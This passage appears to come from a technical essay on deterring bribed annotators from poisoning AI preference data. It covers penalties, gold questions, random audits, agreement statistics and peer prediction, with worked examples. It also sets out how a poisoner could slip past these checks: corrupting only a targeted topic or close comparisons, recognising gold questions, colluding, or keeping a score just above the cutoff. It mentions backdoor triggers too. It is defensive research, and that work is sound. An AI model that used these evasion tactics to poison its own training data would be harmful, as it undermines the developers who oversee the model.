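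Money may not be the best way to improve accuracy. *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies* reports a large controlled experiment in which screening workers for relevant aptitudes and training them improved accuracy, in some cases by more than a payment scheme based on predicting other workers' answers. Screening and training help against carelessness, but a well-trained annotator can still take a bribe, and may then be better at choosing which labels to flip.

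### Bonuses and penalties of equal size

Loss aversion is the tendency to mind losing a sum of money more than one would enjoy gaining it. *Employee incentives* (Nosenzo, 2016) illustrates this with two contracts. One pays $20 plus a $10 bonus for reaching a target, and the other pays $30 minus a $10 penalty for missing it. Both contracts pay the same for the same result, but a loss-averse worker should work harder under the second.

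Nosenzo's review concludes that penalty contracts raise productivity but harm relations between employers and staff, and that firms rarely use them. However, *Bonus versus penalty* (de Quidt, Fallucchi and colleagues, including Nosenzo, 2017) found no difference in effort between bonus and penalty contracts, whether participants knew as they worked if they had reached the target or learned only at the end.

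The disagreement affects how large a deposit a developer needs to require. If an annotator minded losses twice as much as she enjoyed gains, a penalty of about $370 would deter her from taking the $200 bribe as well as a $741 penalty would without loss aversion. She might also mind losing a deposit of her own money more than losing wages she had never received. But after the null result of de Quidt and colleagues, a developer would be unwise to set a lower penalty and rely on loss aversion to make up the difference.

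A penalty can also change who takes the job, but these experiments provide little evidence about that. In the spelling experiment, Ho and colleagues told workers about the bonuses and the promise only after they had accepted the task. In a later experiment, telling workers about a bonus or higher pay before they accepted, rather than after, made no difference to the quality of their work, so those offers do not seem to have attracted better or worse workers. That result may not apply to penalties, because a penalty gives people a reason to turn down the job, which a bonus does not.

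In theory, a penalty should discourage corrupt applicants much more than honest ones. With a $741 penalty, the expected loss per batch is $7.41 for an honest annotator and about $207 for a corrupt one. But an honest applicant does not know how often the vendor penalises people by mistake, and she may overestimate her risk if she doubts her own judgement or distrusts the vendor. The penalty also screens out only people who already intend to poison when they apply. An annotator who signs up honestly and is offered a bribe a month later will have accepted the penalty without worrying about it.

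### The day-care fine

A fine can also increase the behaviour it is meant to reduce. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports how often parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70 at the time) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. The six centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

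Before the fine, these six centres averaged 8.0 late pick-ups per centre per week. The average rose to 16.4 while the fine was in force and to 18.7 in the four weeks after it ended. In the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10.0 to 9.2 and then to 8.3.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The contract had not stated what would happen to parents who came late, so they may have feared a drastic response, such as expelling the child. They then learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine ended. Alternatively, parents may have felt they should not take advantage of a teacher's kindness, but felt free to buy as much lateness as they wanted once it had a price.

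Both could apply to annotators. Someone who vaguely fears that a vendor would close her account or sue her might be relieved to read that corrupt labels carry a $50 fine. An annotator who exaggerates her preferences because she thinks model responses are too long might start to see the fine as the price of more influence.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment with ten centres over 18 weeks, this time following individual families. Lateness again rose under the same fine, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who were already often late. This supports the first result, but both studies were run by the same researchers, with the same small fine, in day-care centres.

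*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports the opposite result in Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town that began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell almost 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Parents had helped design the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. Deschamps and Pénin credit all of these features, but the town introduced them together, so its before-and-after figures cannot show which ones mattered.

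People who read about a similar day-care fine in an online survey also said it would make them come late less often, though this is weaker evidence than what parents actually did.

The Haifa result does not show that a $741 penalty would encourage poisoning. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would have stopped parents from coming late. Lateness is also a mild offence, whereas an annotator who takes a bribe presumably knows she is cheating. Small fixed fines for minor faults seem most likely to encourage the behaviour they punish, especially if the contract implies that paying the fine settles the matter. A vendor could reduce this risk by raising the fine for repeated faults and keeping the right to end the contract.

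### More checks or larger deposits

Becker cited studies finding that offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity, and later research on crime mostly supports this. Durlauf and Nagin found very substantial evidence that making punishment more certain deters crime, but little evidence that making it more severe has a strong effect. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity.

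These findings may not fully apply to deposits. Much of the research on severity concerns prison, where a longer sentence adds time that may be years away, whereas an annotator loses her whole deposit at once. Prison may also make reoffending more likely, partly because inmates can learn from one another how to commit crimes, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence*. Doubling a deposit might therefore deter better than doubling a prison sentence.

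Certain detection is also not enough if the penalty is too small. Parents in Haifa could be sure the centre would notice they were late, but more of them came late after it introduced a small fine.

Suppose the penalty in the running example is $741 and the developer wants to deter bribes of up to $300. It could raise the penalty to about $1,111, or keep it at $741 and audit 50% more batches, which would raise β from 0.28 to 0.42 and α from 0.01 to 0.015. In theory the two deter equally well, and an honest annotator expects to lose about $11.11 per batch under either. The research on crime favours the extra audits, and so does the difficulty of finding another $370 for a deposit. Improving the audits so that β rose to 0.415 while α stayed at 0.01 would be better still, because the honest annotator's expected loss would remain at $7.41.

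Tyler's ranking also supports acting quickly. A vendor that delivers labels in weekly batches could audit each batch before the next is due, instead of settling everything after six weeks. A corrupt annotator would then have less time to do damage, and others would see the penalty sooner. The developer might still need to hold part of the deposit longer, because some corruption becomes visible only after training.

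Annotators can respond only to the risk they believe they face, so extra audits won't deter annotators who don't know about them. This is a reason for the vendor to tell annotators how often it audits and when it has penalised someone. But as in Haifa, precise information can also reassure people. If the vendor published its detection rate of 0.28, an annotator who had assumed that it caught almost everyone would learn that a corrupt batch goes unpunished 72% of the time.

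## Checking contributors against known answers and random audits

In the running example, the detection rate of 0.28 and the false-penalty rate of 0.01 come from testing annotators on gold questions, whose answers the developer already knows. Both rates follow from a few assumptions about how often honest and bribed annotators answer correctly, and change a great deal with the number of questions, the pass mark, and what annotators know about the test.

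### From gold questions to a payment decision

The developer collects comparisons on which careful people almost always agree. It scatters them through each annotator's queue, in the same format as the other items, and states in the contract how many mistakes will cost her money. At the end of the batch, it checks whether her number of correct answers meets a pass mark.

The number of known-answer questions needed depends on their purpose. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* cites a rule of thumb, from research on tasks such as guessing a product's price, that the number should be the square root of the number of labels the worker provides, or about 32 for 1,000 labels. But this rule is meant for estimating a worker's accuracy, and a developer that wants to take a worker's money based on the result probably needs more questions. In the same paper's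 image-labelling experiments, testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards maintained quality better than doing only one.

The running example uses 50 gold questions. An honest annotator gets 90% of them right. A bribed annotator, who flips 10% of her labels and cannot tell which questions are gold, is right if she judges correctly and leaves the label alone, or if she misjudges and then flips it. Her accuracy is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The developer fails anyone with 39 or fewer correct answers. If a is the annotator's accuracy, the binomial formula gives her chance of failing as

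$$\sum_{k=0}^{39}\binom{50}{k}a^k(1-a)^{50-k}$$

This comes to about 0.009 for the honest annotator (rounded to 0.01 in the running example) and about 0.28 for the bribed one. The bribed annotator usually passes because she averages 41 correct answers, which is above the cutoff.

The table shows how both rates change with the cutoff and the number of questions. Each penalty is the smallest that would deter the $200 bribe.

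| Gold questions | Fails with this many correct or fewer | α | β | Minimum penalty | Honest annotator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41 | 0.06 | 0.56 | $400 | $24 |
| 50 | 39 | 0.01 | 0.28 | $741 | $7.41 |
| 200 | 169 | 0.01 | 0.84 | $241 | $2.41 |
| 200 | 164 | 0.0004 | 0.53 | $378 | $0.15 |
| 200 | 156 | 0.0000005 | 0.09 | about $2,300 | less than 1 cent |

More questions help only if the developer also moves the cutoff. In the last row, the cutoff stays at 78%, the same proportion as 39 out of 50. False penalties almost disappear, but the developer also catches far fewer bribed annotators, because a bribed annotator's score now stays closer to her average of 82%, which is above the cutoff. With the cutoff at 169 correct answers, the developer catches 84% of bribed annotators without increasing the number of honest annotators it penalises. The $500 it owes each annotator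 for the batch would more than cover the penalty, so it would not need a deposit.

Adding gold questions is expensive. If a batch of 1,000 labels pays $500, each gold question costs 50 cents in wages and produces no new data. If 10,000 annotators each completed one batch, raising the number of gold questions per batch from 50 to 200 would cost an extra $750,000 but reduce honest annotators' expected losses by only $50,000.

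A cheaper option is to keep 50 questions per batch and judge annotators on four batches together. Someone who takes the bribe every week collects $800, so the penalty must exceed about $964, and the developer must hold the money for four weeks. An honest annotator expects to lose $9.64 over those four weeks, compared with $29.64 under four separate tests.

However, she can still profit by taking the bribe less often. If she flips labels in only one of the four weeks, her average accuracy is 88% and she fails about 8% of the time. Taking the bribe that week earns her $200 and raises her expected loss by around $70.

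### Why annotators drift towards the pass mark

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse this kind of response mathematically. Their annotator chooses a level of commitment, θ, which the company cannot see. In one version of the model, θ is the share of questions she considers properly, and she answers the rest by tossing a coin. In another, θ enters the Bradley–Terry formula:

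$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

With a score gap of 1, as in the Lucifer example, a fully committed annotator (θ = 1) picks the Venus response 73% of the time. At θ = 0.5 she picks it 62% of the time, and at θ = 0 she is guessing.

The company estimates θ from her answers to n gold questions by maximum likelihood, which means finding the value that makes those answers most probable:

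$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(d_i;\theta)$$

Here dᵢ is the i-th gold question together with her answer. In the coin-tossing version, if careful annotators get 90% of gold questions right, her expected accuracy is 0.5 + 0.4θ. A score of 39 out of 50 then gives an estimate of 0.7 for θ. The bribed annotator's 82% corresponds to θ = 0.8, the same as for someone who guesses on a fifth of the questions, so the developer cannot tell from the score alone whether she is a poisoner or a tired worker.

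The annotator receives a base wage W₀, plus a bonus W_b if her estimated commitment reaches a threshold τ. Losing the bonus has the same effect on her incentives as a penalty of that size. She chooses θ to maximise the value of her pay minus the disutility of her effort, E(θ), and she turns the job down if she could do better elsewhere. Liu and colleagues assume that she dislikes risk and that each further improvement in quality takes more effort than the last. They also keep pay within fixed limits, which rules out the enormous punishments in Mirrlees's result.

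If an annotator's commitment stayed fixed above the threshold, more questions would make failure exponentially less likely. In the table, going from 50 to 200 questions at a cutoff of 78% cuts an honest annotator's chance of failing from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 million. But an annotator who is almost certain to pass can put in less effort and still be very likely to pass.

Liu and colleagues first work this out for the simple case in which each gold question produces a score with a mean of θ, a variance of 1 and normally distributed noise. Raising θ slightly increases her expected bonus at the rate

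$$W_b\sqrt{n}\;\phi\big(\sqrt{n}\,(\theta-\tau)\big)$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Well above the threshold φ is close to zero, so extra effort earns her almost nothing. She settles where this rate equals E′(θ), the cost of a little more commitment. Solving for her margin above the threshold gives

$$\theta-\tau=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\log n+2\log\frac{W_b}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,E'(\theta)}\right]}$$

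As n grows, this margin shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to √(log n / n). The noise in her average score shrinks only slightly faster, as 1/√n. The ratio of margin to noise therefore grows very slowly, as √(log n), and her chance of failing falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). The variance of the test outcome falls at the same rate, because it almost equals the probability of failure when failure is rare. Liu and colleagues extend the result to a broad class of likelihood models, and show that in the worst case no pass–fail contract that holds the annotator at the target quality can do better.

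By that formula, going from 50 to 200 questions reduces the variance by a factor of about 2.3. For an annotator who never adjusts, the factor is around 20,000. The formula applies to large numbers of questions, so 2.3 is only a rough estimate. The variance matters because the company has to compensate a cautious annotator for uncertain pay.

Their annotator is saving effort, but a bribe creates much the same incentive. If an outsider pays an annotator for each flipped label, every label she leaves correct costs her a payment, so she has the same reason to flip labels until her expected score is just above the pass mark.

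Instead of setting a pass mark, a developer could deduct a fixed amount for each gold question an annotator gets wrong. With 50 questions, flipping 10% of labels adds four wrong answers on average, so a deduction of $50 each would cancel the $200 bribe. An honest annotator would lose an average of $250 per batch, which the developer would have to add to her base pay. Her total pay would vary with a standard deviation of about $106. With 200 questions, the deduction falls to $12.50 and the standard deviation halves to $53, while the average loss stays at $250. The variance falls as 1/n, where n is the number of gold questions, which is faster than under a pass–fail contract. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a closely related paper, proves that no other contract approaches the ideal outcome at a faster rate.

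Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that deductions give the company less control over the quality an annotator chooses. Deductions also take money from every honest annotator who makes ordinary mistakes, which makes them difficult to present as a penalty for poisoning.

### Choosing the questions

The model works only if gold questions have answers that are known for certain and look like the rest of the batch. Suppose a developer ignored the first requirement and drew its questions at random from ordinary preference data, and honest annotators scored 63% on them, the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF labels. A bribed annotator who flipped 10% of labels would score only 2.6 percentage points lower. A 50-question test that failed 1% of honest annotators would catch about 3% of bribed ones, and the minimum penalty would rise above $11,000.

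The second requirement keeps annotators from spotting the test. Someone who recognises a gold question can take care over it and neglect everything else.

Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model to find suitable questions automatically. For each comparison, the reward model gives a probability p̂ that people would prefer the first response. Its certainty is 2 × |p̂ − ½|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a sure winner. The developer takes the comparisons with the highest certainty, and experts can remove any bad ones. On most of the six preference datasets the researchers tested, the reward model matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the comparisons in the most certain tenth. Because these comparisons come from the ordinary data, they look like the rest of the queue.

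They then tested such questions on 90 people from the crowdwork site Prolific. Each person picked the safer response in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold questions were ordinary-looking comparisons on which the reward model was almost certain. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added sentence that identified them as attention checks and gave the response to select.

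| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven questions: both gold answers right | At least one gold answer wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Openly instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless workers somewhat better, but the experiment was small. With only seven questions, one mistake changes a score by 14 points, so even the larger difference is less than one question per person. At least one instructed check required participants to select the more harmful response, although the page's instructions were to choose the safer one, so a conscientious reader might have failed it. Everybody could earn the bonus, so the results cannot show whether gold questions made anyone work harder. The participants also had no reason to corrupt their answers.

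### Corruption that gold questions miss

The main weakness of gold questions is that they measure accuracy only on the kind of question they contain. Suppose a contributor corrupts her labels on one topic and labels everything else honestly. If none of the gold questions concern that topic, she scores the same 90% as an honest contributor, whether there are 200 questions or 2,000. Her detection rate β then equals the false-penalty rate α, so the deterrence condition fails however large the penalty is.

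Gold questions that cover the targeted topic help a great deal if the developer scores each topic separately. If a batch has five gold questions on each of ten equally common topics, a contributor who flips every label on one topic gets at least four of its five questions wrong about 92% of the time. An honest annotator does that badly on at least one of the ten topics in about 1 batch in 200. But the developer has to guess in advance how an attacker would divide up the data. If the target makes up 1% of the prompts, 50 randomly chosen gold questions miss it about 60% of the time. Backdoor triggers can be much rarer than that.

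Gold questions also can't catch a contributor who corrupts only close comparisons, because the selection method deliberately picks clear ones. In Wu's experiment, reversing close comparisons did more damage than reversing clear ones. Letting a reward model choose the questions is also somewhat circular, because a model trained on poisoned labels may assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

Workers can also learn to recognise gold questions, because developers have a limited supply and workers notice and flag the repeats. In *All That Glitters Is Gold*, Checco, Bates and Demartini describe how a group of colluding workers could exploit this limit. In the later *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, they built a detection system, tested it on data from a commercial crowdwork platform, and report that it withstands various attempts to randomise the questions or generate them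 automatically. Workers who used it spent more time on the gold questions it flagged without neglecting the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. That is reassuring about ordinary workers who want to get paid, but a poisoner with the same information would answer the gold questions honestly and corrupt the rest, and β would again fall to α.

### Random audits as an inspection game

An expert can instead re-label some of an annotator's work after the annotator submits it. Any label, on any topic, could then be checked, and the annotator cannot tell which ones will be because the developer has not chosen them yet.

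The expert's opinion is less certain than a known answer, though. *How Humans Help LLMs* models the check as a count of how often the expert and the annotator agree. The probability of agreement on each label is

$$\frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2}$$

where η is the share of labels the annotator considers properly and c̄ measures how clear the comparisons are. If 90% of annotators and 90% of experts would prefer the same response, c̄ is 0.64. A careful annotator then agrees with the expert 82% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of her labels 75.6%. If only 60% would prefer the same response, c̄ falls to 0.04 and the two rates are 52% and 51.6%, which no affordable audit could tell apart.

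Liu, Wang and colleagues used reward models as a stand-in for human preferences to calculate how many labels an expert would have to check under very favourable assumptions. In three of their four datasets, the expert would have to check between 100 and 500 labels per annotator. The fourth required far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. If an annotator produced 1,000 labels a week, the company would be paying experts to redo as much as half the work. It might as well hire the experts to do the labelling, but it would then need a way to check them. The researchers suggest having annotators label some comparisons twice, which is one of the methods in the next section.

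Since experts cannot check everybody, the developer must decide where to send them. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose treating this as a Stackelberg security game, in which the developer first commits to a set of audit probabilities and the attacker, knowing them, corrupts whatever offers the best return. US air marshals, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles airport have used such models to plan patrols.

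Attackers are unlikely to know a developer's exact audit plan, but annotators may work out which samples or colleagues get rechecked. Kim and colleagues therefore assume a fully informed attacker, because a policy that works against one should also work against an attacker who knows less. For the same reason, audits must be random. If experts checked medical labels only in odd weeks, an annotator who noticed the pattern could safely corrupt labels in even weeks. If they checked a random half of all weeks instead, she would face the same risk every week, even if the developer published the odds. Kim and colleagues similarly object that fixed filters for suspicious data encourage attackers to design examples that fall just below the threshold.

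Audits also need weighting by potential harm, because an equal chance everywhere wastes effort on labels that nobody would pay much to corrupt. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, give a formula that helps with this. Their paper is about people who misreport their circumstances, for instance to claim benefits, but the calculation carries over. If corrupting topic t is worth gₜ to the annotator and the penalty is L, auditing the topic with probability

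$$p_t=\frac{g_t-u}{L}$$

leaves her with an expected gain of u. Setting u to zero everywhere removes the gain from cheating.

Suppose an annotator labels both medical and cooking questions. An outsider would pay her $200 per batch to corrupt the medical labels or $50 to corrupt the cooking labels, because bad medical advice does more harm. The penalty is $741, and an audit of a topic always reveals the truth. To deter her, the developer must audit the medical labels with a probability of 0.27 and the cooking labels with a probability of about 0.07. This averages 0.34 audits per annotator, or around 3,400 per batch for the whole workforce. If the developer split the same number of audits equally, it would audit each topic with a probability of 0.17, and corrupting the medical labels would still earn her about $74 on average.

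Now suppose the developer can pay for only 0.27 audits per annotator. Putting them all into medicine leaves the cooking labels open to anyone who offers $50. If the developer instead audits medical labels with a probability of about 0.236 and cooking labels with a probability of about 0.034, an annotator can expect to gain $25 from corrupting either. Moving a few audits from cooking to medicine works slightly better. At 0.24 and 0.03, she gains about $22 from corrupting medical labels and $28 from corrupting cooking ones, so she chooses cooking. The developer has not prevented the attack but has steered her towards the less harmful one. Das and colleagues use small adjustments of this kind to determine which false report people will make.

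Real audits make mistakes, which the model of Das and colleagues leaves out. If an expert catches a corrupted topic 80% of the time and wrongly faults an honest one 2% of the time, both audit probabilities must be divided by the difference, 0.78. Full deterrence then takes about 0.43 audits per annotator, and roughly 0.9% of honest annotators lose their money in each batch. On close comparisons, these two rates would be much nearer each other, so deterrence would take more audits.

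Kim and colleagues offer a research proposal without experiments, and several parts of it could be difficult to carry out. The developer does not know what an outsider would pay for each topic, and would also have to estimate how much a given set of labels would harm the finished model, despite noise, changes in the data and collusion among annotators. They suggest using weaker language models as cheap auditors, but acknowledge that these may miss subtle corruption. The airport comparison is also limited, because an airport has a fixed list of places to guard, while someone poisoning preference data can choose any phrase as a trigger, and the developer may have no audit category for it.

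## Comparing contributors with one another

A developer with no answer key and no budget for experts can give the same comparison to several annotators and see who disagrees. This check covers every topic in the ordinary data, so the developer does not have to guess which topics an attacker will target. But when two annotators disagree, the developer still has to work out which of them is wrong.

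### Counting agreements

In the running example, honest annotators judge 90% of clear comparisons correctly, and bribed annotators, who flip 10% of their labels, get 82% right. If mistakes are independent, two honest annotators agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, while an honest annotator and a bribed one agree 75.6% of the time.

Suppose 200 of each annotator's 1,000 comparisons also go to a randomly chosen colleague. A cutoff that fails about 1% of honest annotators then catches about half of the bribed ones, and the minimum penalty is roughly $410. The same number of gold questions caught 84%. But shared comparisons cost the developer only about $50 per annotator in duplicated work, compared with $100 for 200 gold questions, because each one tests two people and still produces usable data.

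Agreement rates can look impressive when one answer is much more common than the other. If two annotators each pick the longer response 80% of the time at random, without reading anything, they agree on 68% of comparisons. Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, removes this effect:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Here an agreement rate of 68% gives a kappa of 0, and 82% gives 0.44. A low kappa indicates that the labels carry little information, but it does not show who is responsible.

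### Estimating accuracy and answers together

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating both the right answers and each annotator's accuracy when the developer knows neither. It alternates between estimating the answers from the annotators' accuracies and estimating their accuracies from those answers. They developed it for doctors who recorded different facts about the same patients.

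Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each label the same 100 comparisons, with the results below. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that each person has a single accuracy rate and that either response is equally likely to be better. The full method estimates each person's error rate separately for each true answer, and also estimates how common each answer is.

| Votes | Comparisons | Final probability that the majority is right |
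|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 44 | 98% |
| Ana disagrees with the other two | 12 | 40% |
| Ben disagrees with the other two | 14 | 77% |
| Chloe disagrees with the other two | 30 | 96% |

The developer starts by treating the majority answer as correct. By that measure, Ana is right 88% of the time, Ben 86% and Chloe 70%. The developer then uses these rates to calculate how likely each majority answer is to be right. When Ana disagrees with the other two, for example, the majority has a 66% chance of being right, so the developer gives her partial credit for those comparisons. Recalculating everyone's accuracy this way gives 86%, 84% and 63%. After many more rounds, the estimates settle at 90%, 80% and 60%.

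With these accuracies, the developer should side with Ana when she disagrees with both colleagues. The probability that she is right and both of them are wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.072, while the probability that she is wrong and both of them are right is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.048. Her answer is therefore correct in 60% of these disagreements. A majority vote would have overruled her on all 12 comparisons and counted each one as her mistake.

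Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% fit the same table equally well if every answer is reversed. The developer can choose between the two solutions only by assuming that annotators are usually right.

The method also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, but colluders do not. Suppose Ben and Chloe take a bribe and submit identical answers, 82% of them correct, while Ana works honestly and gets 90% right. The best-fitting solution estimates Ben's and Chloe's accuracy at 100%, because they never disagree, and Ana's at 76%. A developer that fined the annotator with the lowest estimated accuracy would therefore fine Ana, the only honest one.

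### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction is a way of paying people for honest reports when nobody knows the right answer. Its simplest form pays an annotator whenever her answer matches a randomly chosen colleague's, but this can reward her for reporting the popular answer instead of her own.

Suppose the longer response is better in 80% of comparisons, and annotators judge correctly 75% of the time. An annotator who prefers the shorter response has only a 43% chance of being right, because longer responses are usually better. A colleague has a 46% chance of also picking the shorter one, so the annotator is more likely to match the colleague by reporting the longer one. If all annotators picked the longer response every time without reading, they would always agree, while honest annotators would agree only 62.5% of the time.

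Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a correction for chance agreement in 2013. An annotator earns a point if she and a colleague agree on a comparison they both labelled. She loses a point if her answer to a second comparison matches his answer to a third, unrelated one. Neither knows in advance which comparisons will be used for the reward and which for the penalty.

An annotator who always picks the longer response now earns nothing on average, because she gains a point on every shared comparison and loses one on every unrelated pair. Honest annotators agree on 62.5% of shared comparisons but only 54.5% of unrelated ones, so they earn 0.08 points on average. The annotator who preferred the shorter response also does better by saying so. Her colleague picks the shorter response 46% of the time when she prefers it, but only 35% of the time overall. She therefore gains an average of 0.11 points by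 reporting honestly and loses the same amount by reporting the longer response.

If a contributor flips a random 10% of her labels, her expected score falls by a fifth. To outweigh a $200 bribe, the payment based on her score must average at least $1,000 per batch. If the developer wants to spend only $500, it has to charge her $500 upfront, much like a deposit.

Honesty is an equilibrium under this rule if no annotator can gain by lying while everyone else is honest. This requires that when an annotator holds an opinion, her colleagues are more likely than usual to share it. The comparisons must also look interchangeable before anyone reads them closely, so that nobody can predict a colleague's answer from a superficial feature.

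There may be other equilibria, some with higher scores than honest labeling. If everyone reverses every label, they score the same 0.08 as honest annotators. If everyone instead chooses the response with a bulleted list, which is the longer response in half of the comparisons, they agree on all shared comparisons and half of the unrelated ones. They then score 0.5 points, more than six times the honest score, with almost no effort.

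### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models instead of people. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. If A is the answer it has to predict and B is the answer it sees, the participant who gave B receives

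$$\log P(A\mid B)-\log P(A)$$

In the example above, an annotator who reports the shorter response raises the predicted chance that a colleague will do the same from 35% to 46%. The annotator scores log(0.46/0.35), or about 0.28, if the colleague also reports the shorter response, and about −0.19 if the colleague reports the longer one.

The expert does not need to be as capable as the participants, because it only has to identify which answers help it predict others. Qiu and colleagues tested models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters. In one experiment, they used DPO to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model, which earlier training had made less truthful, to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The model recovered most of the lost truthfulness even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. The usual alternative is to have a language model judge the answers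 directly, but such judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size.

The mathematical guarantee is harder to satisfy. If all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and none pays better on average. Real people and models have different beliefs, so Qiu and colleagues prove a second result for large, diverse groups drawn from the same population. It is enough for the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least

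$$\frac{16(I+L)}{\varepsilon}\log\left(\frac{I+L}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{p}\right)$$

Here, I is an upper bound on how much one answer can reveal about another, L is an upper bound on how far beliefs differ, and |𝒜| is the number of possible answers. ε is the most anyone can gain by lying, and p is the chance that the guarantee fails.

For a choice between two responses, with I + L = 1, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the formula requires about 626 participants and as many experts. A workforce of 10,000 annotators would easily supply the participants. For written answers of up to 1,023 characters, the same settings require about 800,000 of each. These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary. The training experiment succeeded with only four participants, which is evidence that the method can work in small groups, though the theorem does not explain why.

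### Asking the same annotator twice

Comparing an annotator with herself avoids differences of taste between people. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues propose repeating some comparisons later in her queue and counting how often she gives the same answer. If η is again the share of comparisons she considers properly, her two answers match with probability

$$\frac{1+(1-\delta)\eta}{2}$$

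where δ measures how inconsistent she is even when she is careful. In their main simulations of contracts, Liu and colleagues set δ to 0.02. A fully careful annotator then repeats her answer 99% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of her comparisons does so 89% of the time. If the developer repeats 50 comparisons and fails anyone who contradicts herself three times or more, it fails 1.4% of careful annotators and 92% of the guessers. An expert would have to check about 500 labels to separate them as well, even on comparisons where 90% of people prefer the same response.

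The saving depends on δ, which is probably higher on close comparisons, where a careful person may well change her mind. But expert checks also work very badly on these. When 60% of people prefer one response, a repeated comparison gives nearly 200 times as much information about a contributor's effort as an expert check does, even if δ is 0.5.

Better information about an annotator's effort also makes contracts cheaper. Liu and colleagues calculate the saving using Fisher information, which measures how well a check distinguishes slightly different levels of effort. On the clearer comparisons, with η at 0.9 and δ at 0.02, a repeat carries about seven times the Fisher information of an expert check. If the annotator's pay rises steadily with her score, using repeats instead of expert checks reduces the company's loss from being unable to observe her effort directly by the same factor. Under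 a pass–fail bonus, the loss falls by a factor of only about 2.7. If she is indifferent to risk, the company loses nothing even with a noisy check, as long as it can make her pay depend steeply enough on the result.

However, Liu and colleagues designed the method for tired or careless workers, and a poisoner can easily pass it. An annotator who flips a random 10% of her labels each time would often contradict herself, but one who flips every label on a chosen topic gives the same corrupt answer twice and passes as a careful worker. Someone who always picks the longer response without reading also passes.

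### Fining people who disagree

Comparing annotators with one another catches more kinds of corruption, but it becomes unfair when they honestly disagree. Suppose that on 10% of comparisons, 20% of annotators prefer a gentle response and the rest prefer a blunt one. On the other comparisons, honest annotators agree 82% of the time, as before. An annotator in the minority then agrees with her colleagues on 75.8% of all comparisons, almost exactly the same rate as a bribed annotator.

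The earlier test on 200 shared comparisons would catch about 50 of the 100 bribed annotators. About 1,000 of the 2,000 people who prefer gentle answers would also fail it, and each would pay a fine of roughly $410. To avoid the fine, they would have to report that they prefer the blunt response.

TRUST (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a proposed network of people and models that check AI outputs and label data, uses penalties of this kind. Human auditors put down deposits and vote on whether a piece of work is correct. Each auditor first submits a scrambled version of her vote so that nobody can copy it, and she cannot change or hide the vote later. Verdicts require about two-thirds of the votes, weighted by deposit.

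An auditor earns R if her vote matches the consensus. If it does not, she either earns nothing or loses P from her deposit, depending on chance. The probability of losing it falls from p_max to p_min as her reputation r rises from 0 to 1. If she disagrees with the consensus on a share e of her votes, she can expect to earn

$$(1-e)R-e\,P\,\big[p_{\min}+(p_{\max}-p_{\min})(1-r)\big]$$

per vote. Her reputation moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after each match and towards 0 after each mismatch, so in the long run it averages 1 − e. Huang and colleagues suggest R = 6, P = 8, p_min = 0.35 and p_max = 0.5. If an honest auditor errs on 10% of votes and the consensus is always right, her average reputation is 0.9 and a mismatch costs her 8 with probability 0.365. She earns 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 8 × 0.365, or about 5.11 per vote.

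| Auditor | Votes that match the consensus | Average earnings per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, errs on 10% of votes | 90% | 5.11 |
| Same auditor, bribed to flip 10% | 82% | 4.38 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1.30 |
| Always votes wrongly | 0% | −4.00 |
| Honest, in a group where the corrupt majority always votes wrongly | 10% | −2.89 |
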